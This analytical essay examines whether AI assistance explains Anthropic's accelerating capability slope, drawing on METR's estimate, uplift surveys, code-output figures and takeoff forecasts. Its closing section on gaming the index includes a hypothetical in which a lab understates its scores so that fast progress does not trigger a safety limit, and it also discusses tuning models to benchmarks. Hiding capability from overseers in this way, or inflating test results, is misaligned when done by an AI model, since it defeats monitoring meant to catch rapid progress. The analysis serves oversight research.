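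A new training method is harder to spot from outside, but pretraining loss can help. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and pointed out that loss doesn't capture the effects of later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, which is below o1.

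If a lab's index scores start rising faster while its loss keeps falling at the old rate, the cause is probably reinforcement learning or another stage of training after pretraining. If the loss also starts falling faster, pretraining has improved. Neither pattern shows whether people or AI found the improvement.

A larger class of model would produce a jump in the index, followed by progress at the old pace. Training compute figures for each model would show whether this had happened. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports, citing Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, that most of the year's Claude releases, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. That makes an enormous training run a less likely explanation for the Mythos models. But a model could take less than 10²⁶ operations and still use several times as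 much compute as its predecessor.

A lab that is behind can also speed up by copying what rivals have published, hiring their staff, and avoiding approaches that failed for them. Its progress should slow again as it catches up. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set every record from the summer of 2025 until June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7. Catching up could therefore explain some of Anthropic's speed in late 2025. It is a weaker explanation for the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic had no clear leader to copy and its unreleased models were still on the steeper line.

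### What METR's 80% means

Of these causes, METR ruled out outright only faster growth in training compute. It thought non-AI factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, when the trend first steepened. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed a majority of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%, was due to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

On the AECI, the slope rose from about 15 points a year to 29. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 14 points, it adds about 11 points a year, and Anthropic would be gaining about 18 without it. If AI is responsible for half, Anthropic would be gaining about 22. These estimates hold only if the acceleration is as large as METR's central estimate.

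Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. It also redacted at least one competing explanation, an unidentified non-AI factor that one of the quoted researchers favored, so readers can't judge whether METR was right to give that factor little weight. The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of a few well-informed people who had seen the data.

Percentages are also awkward for dividing credit between causes that multiply each other. Suppose AI raises a lab's pace by a factor of 1.4 and extra compute for experiments raises it by another 1.4, for a total of 1.96. Without AI the pace would drop back to 1.4, so AI accounts for 58% of the gain. The same calculation also credits compute with 58%, so the two shares add up to more than 100%.

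Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes an argument of this kind against METR's figure. He borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labor, whether human or AI, and $C$ is the compute available for research. If AI triples what researchers can do and compute stays fixed, progress rises by a factor of 1.8. But untested ideas are of little use, so the lab has a strong incentive to triple its research compute as well, and then progress triples. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls to less than half when such a scale-up is taken into account, and says the result does not depend on this formula.

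METR is confident about training compute, but his argument is about compute for experiments, which is a different quantity. He has no record of the scale-up, though, and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. And if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, you could fairly credit AI with some of the benefit. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of compute still matters for forecasting, because a lab can run short of chips or money even while its AI keeps improving.

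### One doubling per lab, at different times

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) offers a rival to METR's account. The slope of the industry's frontier roughly doubled in 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. Looking at each lab separately, nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then led the industry for a while. Progress in Claude models did not accelerate in 2024 but did in late 2025, and the public index also shows this later acceleration. As far as the noisy data show, the change was much like OpenAI's, with the slope suddenly doubling between two roughly straight stretches.

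Many people attribute the 2025 break to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. Nobody proposed that explanation for the 2024 break, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Each lab's pace has also doubled only once, and the frontier hasn't reached four times the original trend. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic got working about a year after OpenAI, could have caused both breaks.

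The similar size of the two breaks is weak evidence, because neither size is known precisely. Epoch AI's interval for the 2024 ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and METR's estimates for Anthropic run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. Estimates for two unrelated changes could easily both be near 2.

Kaplan's figures give the argument some support. OpenAI gained 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024, with no change in loss, while Anthropic gained 10 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet. So reinforcement learning seems to have lifted OpenAI's models further at first. But Anthropic's gain shows that it was benefiting from later-stage training well before October 2025, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, came out that February. METR's baseline includes the gains from that period, so late reinforcement learning can explain the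 break only if Anthropic greatly expanded it afterwards.

METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's idea, because a lab can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without changing the total. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each, so its evaluators could probably test the idea directly, but readers of the public report can't.

The slopes before the breaks fit the argument less well. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's earlier slope as a bit higher than OpenAI's. By Epoch AI's figures, the industry's frontier rose 8.3 points a year before its break in 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, while Claude models rose 14.3 points a year from June 2024 to February 2026. Anthropic was therefore already improving at about the industry's post-2024 rate before its own break. Its later slope of 29 points a year is about three and a half times the industry's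 original slope, which is not far from the fourfold speedup that supposedly did not happen. The comparison is rough because the 29 comes from the AECI and the 8.3 from the public index, but it suggests that one late doubling is too little to account for Anthropic's present speed.

OpenAI seems to have sped up again in 2026, at least in pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, the usual measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Reinforcement learning can't be the direct cause, because the losses were measured before it.

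The public index shows no clear second break for OpenAI through April 2026. OpenAI's score rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and by about 18 points a year from then to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the two rates could be the same. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's newest internal model, from November 2026, combines a large drop in loss with a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. So both labs were improving their pretraining quickly in 2026, which reinforcement learning alone can't explain. AI assistance might explain it, but so might bigger models or better data.

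In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst argues that the index accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding could have helped anyone at a lab. Based on anecdotal evidence, he dates that help to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came out in September 2025. He suspects the acceleration is temporary, because the labs are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point.

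His timing rules out AI as the cause of the 2024 break. It is less conclusive for Anthropic's break, which came in October 2025, just as those tools appeared. That was still very early for AI to have had much effect, because better tools take time to produce better models. The dates best fit a mixed account, in which something like expanded reinforcement learning steepened the slope in late 2025 and AI assistance has since become much of what keeps it steep. METR's judgment is similar, although METR may have reached it for other reasons.

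The two pure explanations differ in what they predict for the next models:

| | Late reinforcement learning | AI speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's slope | Stays near 29 points a year, then eases as the method runs out of room | Keeps rising as the models get better at research |
| OpenAI's slope | No second break, since it has already had this one | A second break once its own agents help enough |
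| Pretraining loss | Keeps falling at the old rate | Can fall faster as well |

dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. Once that share stops growing, a lab can expand reinforcement learning only as fast as its total compute grows.

It will take a while to tell from the index which column is right. Suppose Anthropic's slope rises evenly from 29 points a year to 58 over the next twelve months. After six months, its best model would score only about 3.6 points higher than if the slope had stayed at 29, which is roughly the size of the error in a single score. After a year the gap would be 14.5 points, too large to miss. The loss data changed sooner, and they are some evidence against the first column, but they don't establish the second.

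### What researchers say about their own speed

If AI is the main cause, Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more done than before, which can be checked directly. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. By the autumn, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models.

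It is unclear what people mean by such a number. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt uses a strict definition, serial labor acceleration, under which an uplift of 4 is worth as much as every researcher doing everything four times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking. By this definition, someone who spends half the day coding and now does that part twelve times as fast, with everything else unchanged, has an uplift of only about 1.8, though it would be natural for them to answer "twelve".

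Greenblatt thought in April that a true fourfold uplift at Anthropic was very unlikely. He wanted a third party to question employees who understood the different definitions. His skepticism has a mixed record, since Mowshowitz reports that he also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate was well above that.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the company for relying partly on a staff survey. It found that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the survey's framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

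In its own survey, published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The speed figure should be higher, because people use AI for many tasks that weren't worth doing by hand. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR listed reasons to doubt that the true effects were this large.

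The best reason to distrust all such figures is an experiment METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is almost no evidence about Anthropic in late 2026. The gap between AI's perceived and actual effect on speed is more relevant, though it may be smaller at Anthropic, because part of it came from inexperience with AI and Anthropic's researchers have plenty of experience.

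The experiment has become difficult to repeat. In February, METR (2026) reported that between 30% and 50% of the developers in its follow-up said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably the heaviest users too. METR concluded that its estimate was likely a lower bound on the true effect for those developers. A randomized trial is the most trustworthy way to measure uplift, but it becomes less reliable as the uplift grows, because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

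### Eight times as much code

Records of researchers' output avoid the problem of self-report. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies for researcher uplift. He starts from a standard economic formula in which research output depends on both code and everything else a researcher does. If AI multiplies code output by $M$ and leaves the other work unchanged, the uplift is

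$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the uplift is 2.8.

The uplift depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time out of coding, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI has made each hour of coding more than twenty times as productive. The uplift is still about 2.75 because researchers have more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, so the same rise means that each hour has become only about four times as productive, and the uplift is about 3.1. The assumed coding share, $\beta$, matters much more. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 with a share of 30% and 4.3 with 70%. Kwa says a more thorough analysis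 should vary $\beta$.

Kwa then considers why the eightfold increase in code might overstate the uplift. AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code, which lowers the uplift estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code may also be wordier. In the 2025 trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. A middle value of 1.83 would make the real increase in code about 4.4 times and the uplift about 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as a web page for viewing a project's to-do list that nobody would have built by hand. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

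Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and the formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. On wordiness, Kwa replies that code output rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so a change in style can't explain much of it. This is a convincing answer on wordiness, but it doesn't rule out an increase in unneeded code.

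AI may also speed up work other than coding, though Kwa assumes it does not. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, his basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. In April 2026, however, Anthropic said its own acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

The quarterly figures also help date when AI could have become the main cause. At the end of 2025, with 2.5 times as much code, Kwa's basic formula gives an uplift of only 1.6, before any discount for wordiness. Research also needs compute, and Kwa thinks doubling a lab's overall pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, so AI was probably not the main reason Anthropic's slope first steepened. By the middle of 2026, an uplift of 2 to 3 could have explained much, but not all, of a doubling. For METR's 80% to be right about October, the uplift must have kept rising over the summer. The staff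 reports suggest it did, but they are the least reliable evidence.

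## Whether the slope could rise several-fold

METR estimates that Anthropic's slope has already about doubled. For the slope to reach three or four times its old value, researcher uplift would have to rise much further, and the extra work would have to keep producing better models. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the uplift required.

### From uplift to index points

Research labor and computing power for experiments together produce better software, meaning better training methods, model designs and data. Better software and more training compute together produce more capable models. As formulas:

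$$s = L^{a}\,C^{1-a}, \qquad R = w\,s + (1-w)\,k$$

Here $R$ is the slope ratio and $s$ is how many times faster software improves than before. $L$ is research labor and $C$ is compute for experiments, each as a multiple of what it would have been at its old growth rate. A researcher uplift of 4 makes $L$ equal to 4. The exponent $a$ is the weight of labor relative to experiments, $w$ is the share of the old progress that came from software, and $k$ is how many times faster training compute grows than before.

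Suppose that software supplied 60% of the old progress, that software progress scales with the square root of labor ($a = 0.5$), and that both kinds of compute keep growing at their old rates. Software would then have supplied 9 of Anthropic's old 15 points a year, and training compute the other 6. For the slope to reach 30, software would have to supply 24 points, 2.7 times as many as before, which would take about 7 times the labor. For the slope to reach 60, software would have to supply 54 points, 6 times as many as before, which would take 36 times the labor. Going from a doubled slope to a quadrupled one would therefore take about five times as much labor.

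These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In April 2026, Greenblatt combined his labor exponent of 0.55 with the assumption that software supplied two-thirds of progress. Under those assumptions, quadrupling labor makes software improve 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the rate of overall progress requires about 5.3 times as much labor. He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

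Anthropic was far more conservative at the time. It estimated that doubling its pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, or about a 40-fold uplift if you start from the fourfold gain its staff reported. Using Greenblatt's figure for software's share of progress, that corresponds to a labor exponent of only 0.25.

| Assumptions | Labor needed for a slope ratio of 2 | Labor needed for a slope ratio of 4 |
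|---|---|---|
| Software 60%, exponent 0.5 | 7 times | 36 times |
| Software two-thirds, exponent 0.7 | 4 times | 11 times |
| Software two-thirds, exponent 0.55 (Greenblatt's best guess) | 5 times | 22 times |
| Software two-thirds, exponent 0.3 | 21 times | 290 times |
| Software two-thirds, exponent 0.25 (from Anthropic's estimate) | 40 times | 950 times |

Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, so the largest numbers mean little more than "out of reach".

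METR's result is evidence against the last row. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace by a factor of about 1.7. With an exponent of 0.25, that would have required an uplift of about 18, which is more than even Anthropic's staff report. With Greenblatt's best guess for the exponent, it would have required an uplift of about 3.7.

### Why a fixed uplift would not hold the slope up

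So far the model gives the slope at the moment the extra labor arrives. Afterwards, progress gets harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Even before AI helped much, labs kept adding researchers and chips, yet the index rose in a roughly straight line, so the added effort must have gone into offsetting the growing difficulty.

You can use that to estimate how fast the effect of an uplift fades. Kwa (2026) estimates that compute grows threefold a year, and dprkay's lower guess for growth in research staff was 1.5-fold. If total research effort scales with the square root of each, it used to grow about 2.1-fold a year, which was only enough to keep the slope at 15. Suppose a sevenfold uplift arrives overnight and stays at seven. The slope ratio starts at 2, then falls to about 1.45 after six months and about 1.25 after a year. The lab ends up about 12 points above its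 old trend with its slope back at 15, which would look much like a jump on a chart.

The slope stays at twice its old value only if uplift keeps growing, by about twelvefold a year on these assumptions or sevenfold with Greenblatt's. If staff reports of fourfold uplift in March and twelvefold in the autumn are accurate, uplift has been growing nearly sevenfold a year, which is about fast enough to sustain a doubled slope. Sustaining a slope four times the old value would take growth of several hundredfold a year or more. Human researchers with better tools could not provide that, but AI systems that do the research themselves might, because each advance would make them more numerous and more capable.

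Cotra makes a similar calculation in her November 2026 essay. She reasons that software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this to a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then squares those numbers, since she takes labor and experiments to be about equally important, and gets an uplift of 4 to 9. She raises the figure to about 10 because Anthropic has been picking the easy improvements at the faster rate for several months. She calls the estimate very uncertain.

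This is uplift in Greenblatt's strict sense, equivalent to every researcher doing everything ten times as fast. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring more people, no matter how many.

### How the acceleration could compound

Cotra claims that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The arithmetic behind such claims assumes that each doubling of a lab's pace requires the same amount of progress. If Anthropic's pace took twelve months to double, the next doubling would take six months, because the lab is now moving twice as fast, and the one after that would take three. All the doublings after the first would together take another twelve months. Starting from 30 points a year in October 2026, the slope would reach 60 in April 2027 and 120 in July.

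The index does not yet show this pattern. METR fitted a single constant slope to the period since October 2025, and the published result doesn't show that slope still rising. The extrapolation also requires each gain in capability to produce a large enough gain in research labor. Under the assumptions above, each index point that Anthropic gained from software took about 9% more research effort than the one before. If compute stays fixed and research effort scales with the square root of labor, labor has to rise 18% per point, or double about every four points, to keep up with that growing requirement. The loop accelerates without extra chips if labor grows faster than this, and can't sustain itself if labor grows more slowly.

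According to staff reports, uplift tripled over roughly 17 index points, or one doubling every 11 points, which is well short of the required rate. The comparison is crude because the reports are unreliable and a different labor exponent would change the threshold. But it suggests that by 2026 AI had made Anthropic much faster, and that the loop could not yet run on software alone.

The gain per point may be growing, though. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that recent ECI points must have added more to AI's effect on software research than earlier ones did. A plausible reason is that a better model speeds up only part of the work while people still do much of it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the stage after AI has taken over all the work. Research labor is then proportional to the level of the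 software, so every improvement directly enlarges the workforce.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each link in the loop separately. He now thinks each gain on the index produces much more research labor than he had assumed, because Anthropic's labor grew so much during about two years' worth of ordinary index progress. He has changed his mind much less about whether extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute. He considers the evidence a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but thinks "it could still go either way".

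### What could hold it back

Experiments are the most obvious constraint. In the formula above, enough labor can produce any speedup, even with no extra compute. That is doubtful, because at some point researchers have far more ideas than they can test. Economists often use a formula that allows for this:

$$s = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is negative, adding labor can speed up progress only up to a limit. With $\rho = -1$ and compute on its old path, software can never improve more than twice as fast, and the slope ratio stays below 1.6. With $\rho = -0.4$, doubling the slope takes 14 times the labor instead of 7, and the slope ratio stays below 3.8, so the slope cannot quadruple.

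METR's estimate is evidence against a ceiling as low as 1.6, although its range goes down to 1.3. It can't distinguish a ceiling of 3.8 from no ceiling, because the two formulas differ little until labor has grown a lot. Davidson reaches the same conclusion. The doubling weakens the case for the most extreme version of the compute bottleneck, but does not test the more moderate view that compute caps progress at several times today's pace.

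A lab can also buy more compute. Kwa calculates that with eight times the compute in two years and an uplift of about 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast. But labs' compute already grows slightly faster than that, so most of the 2.5-fold contribution from compute would offset harder problems.

Some improvements may also require larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of a model for each input. It might save 10% of the compute in a small run and three-quarters of it in one 100,000 times larger. If many discoveries are like this, software progress would also slow at a lab whose training compute stopped growing. Davidson argues that the slowdown is probably small, because companies likely measure software progress every few months,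 and training runs don't grow enough in that time for scale to account for much of the measured gain.

Training time limits how quickly the loop can repeat. In the compounding schedule, the doubling after July 2027 would take six weeks, but a large training run can last three months. The schedule would fail at that point unless labs could improve models without new long runs. That may be possible. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that further training of today's pretrained models is enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

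Work that AI can't yet do also limits uplift. If a tenth of the original work stays at human speed and researchers can't do without it, uplift can't exceed 10, however fast the rest becomes. For uplift to reach 36, less than 3% of the original work could stay at human speed. Researchers can partly avoid this limit by doing more of the work that AI speeds up. Kwa shows that if researchers had spent half their time coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, Anthropic's code output could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold. Some of the extra code may have little value, but such a strict limit looks wrong.

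In late 2025, Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that AI could speed up engineering a lot before overall progress changed much. He gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. To show what it would require, he sketched a path on which research engineers worked almost 3 times as fast by June 2026 and 5 times as fast by September. Kwa's estimate of a roughly 2.5-fold speedup for Anthropic's researchers in mid-2026 is not far below that path, which weakens the case for a long delay between faster engineering and faster progress.

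METR looked for bottlenecks directly and saw no evidence that significant ones would arise in the next twelve months. This is the best-informed judgment available, but METR was not confident in it, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even if no bottlenecks arise in the first year, the lab could still reach a ceiling in the second.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, changed its mind quickly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), the group said its forecasts had hardly moved. It preferred to track uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help, and extrapolate that quantity's doubling time.

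METR's report came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

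They reached this view by several routes:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line puts the superhuman researcher at July or September 2027, with no further acceleration.
- Extrapolating the uplift that staff report puts it in mid-2028.
- Extrapolating the growing gain in uplift per ECI point puts it at July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago.
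- Keeping only those runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November gives a median of February 2027.

The last method deserves the least weight because it relies on the tail of a model that had just made a poor prediction. Also requiring the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the predicted date later. The straight-line forecast is more informative here because it shows that Anthropic could automate its research with the slope still near 29. A several-fold rise might come only afterwards. METR's wide uncertainty also applies to all the forecasts that start from 1.7.

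Other forecasts vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that automated research will compress so much progress into one year that superintelligence arrives by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI better than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%.

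These forecasts concern milestones, and turning them into slopes takes further assumptions. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* comes closer by estimating how much faster progress would be if AI did all the research but the feedback loop fell short of an explosion. The number of AI researchers would then grow with compute instead of with hiring, and part of each improvement would feed back into the next. This feedback multiplies the speedup by $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ measures its strength and an explosion requires $r$ above 1. The multiplier is 2 when $r$ is 0.5 and 5 when $r$ is 0.8. Davidson's quick best guesses imply that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast and total progress 2.1 times as fast. If that is right, a lasting slope ratio of 4 would need feedback close to the explosive level or much faster growth in compute.

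After Claude Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered a scenario in which Anthropic stayed at about three times its old pace, though it called that model a likely outlier. Claude Opus 5 later scored about ten points lower than it would have at that pace.

A forecast of the slope needs a precise rule for settling it, or forecasters can argue about the breakpoint afterwards. A workable question might be whether a line through Anthropic's record-setting models from November 2026 to October 2027, dated by first internal use, will rise at least 60 AECI points a year. The rule should also require all the scores to come from one fit and cover the case where fewer than four models qualify.

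### Whether the index would show it

A several-fold rise could happen without appearing on the index. If tests have the steepness assumed in the earlier worked example, a model's score climbs from 10% to 90% over about 26 points, which takes 21 months at 15 points a year and about five months at 60. To avoid saturation at the faster rate, test designers would have to produce hard new benchmarks four times as fast, and they may not be able to speed up design and checking that much.

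A lab might also make discoveries that it doesn't put into its models. Larsen and colleagues point out that if companies agreed to limit how capable their models became in pretraining, they would still have an incentive to improve their methods. The unused methods would pile up, and a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly. Until then, the index would miss part of the acceleration. A lab could also use its improvements to make models cheaper to run, which the index doesn't measure.

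The public index may already be missing part of an acceleration. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, but the company's scores through April showed no clear break from the earlier trend. New methods take months to reach released models, and longer release delays would flatten the public slope further. If the delay grew from two months to eight during a year in which a lab gained 60 points, its public scores would rise by only 40.

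If the models are tested and the scores are available, confirming a very steep slope takes less time than confirming a modest one. Suppose a lab produces a new frontier model every three months, and each score has a typical error of 2.5 points, about what Anthropic's interval for Opus 5 implies. To avoid mistaking a jump for a faster pace, you fit a line to the new models alone. The 95% margin on its slope shrinks quickly:

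| New frontier models | Months from first to last | Margin on the slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | ±28 |
| 3 | 6 | ±14 |
| 4 | 9 | ±9 |
| 5 | 12 | ±6 |

A slope of 60 would stand out clearly from METR's 29 after three models and six months. Detecting a rise from 15 to 30 would take four models and nine months. These estimates assume independent errors and a steady slope. If the slope were still climbing, a fitted line would give only its average over the period. Epoch AI's smooth curves would describe a climbing slope better, but fitting them reliably takes more models.

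A fourfold rise would also be harder to attribute to the choice of scale. METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the scale used. If a ratio of 4 varied in the same proportion, it would range from 2.3 to 6.1, and even the lowest figure would be a large acceleration. The main weakness would be that confirming the rise takes six months, which is too long for an early warning because in the compounding schedule the slope doubles again within three months of reaching 60.

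## How the index could be gamed

A lab's index scores can rise faster than its models improve if the models get better mainly at the tests. To see how much of a slope this could explain, split each measured score into two parts:

$$M(t) = C(t) + I(t)$$

The measured score $M$ is the sum of $C$, the capability the index is meant to measure, and $I$, score inflation, all in index points. The measured slope is therefore the slope of $C$ plus the yearly change in $I$. If every model scores 5 points too high, the slope is still correct.

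The table below describes a lab that gained 15 points a year before the breakpoint, while inflation stayed constant.

| True slope after the breakpoint | Yearly change in inflation | Measured slope | Measured ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | +5 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| 15 | +15 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | −7 | 23 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the lab has doubled its pace but understates its scores by 7 more points each year. It might do this if fast progress would trigger a safety limit.

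Making the slope falsely appear to double would require inflating scores a lot. At the steepness assumed in the earlier worked example, a model whose true score on a benchmark is 50% would have to score 93% to appear 15 points better on the index, with similar inflation on nearly every benchmark that still separates models. The lab would then need another 15 points of inflation the next year. A trick that works only once produces a jump, and its effect on the measured ratio shrinks over time. If it adds 5 points, the ratio is 1.33 after one year and falls to 1.17 after two.

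Gaming can also hide an acceleration if it was already inflating the index by a growing amount before the breakpoint. Suppose gaming adds 5 points a year both before and after the breakpoint, while the true slope doubles from 10 to 20 points a year. The measured slope then rises from 15 to 25, a ratio of 1.67 instead of 2.

Combining benchmarks limits the effect of gaming if the lab games only a few of them. If $n$ benchmarks carry equal weight and gaming adds $d$ points to $k$ of them, the index rises by roughly $dk/n$. Adding 15 points to one of the 11 evaluations behind Claude Opus 4.8's score would have raised that score by 1.4, and adding them to one of the 67 behind Claude Mythos 5's would have raised it by 0.2. Saturated benchmarks don't count toward $n$, so a long list can offer less protection than it seems to. Gaming that adds 15 points to every benchmark raises the index by 15,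 however many benchmarks there are.

### Training for the tests

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which makes its index overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. METR considered whether one of its Anthropic results could be explained by Claude models being less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

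Tuning a model for one benchmark seems to help little on others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares seven public models tuned for SWE-bench with the models they started from, on four other benchmarks. The tuned models did worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons and better in 10. Each model had only one run per benchmark, so a split this uneven could easily arise by chance, but the results show no sign of a broad gain. An index with many kinds of test would therefore dilute the effect of this sort of tuning.

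A lab could also tune its models for a format that many benchmarks share. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, which have had little or no training beyond pretraining, from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, both gaps shrank to about half a percentage point.

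The newer models had apparently practiced this kind of task already. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no advantage under the usual scoring method, which takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models had a large advantage. Memorization can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same both times. Skill at answering multiple-choice questions raised scores on several benchmarks at once.

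Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a school example of the same problem. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils' scores rise together on two different tests and become a worse measure of what the pupils know. They call this causal Goodhart, in which an intervention changes the relationship between a measure and the goal behind it.

This is the clearest documented case of score inflation that grew over time and made progress look faster. But the models were small by today's standards, and the comparison held compute fixed, so it isn't evidence against the gains from larger training runs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this kind of training misconduct, and some of it is useful to customers, who want models that follow a format. It makes the slope misleading when newer models have had more of it than older ones and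 people attribute the whole difference in scores to capability.

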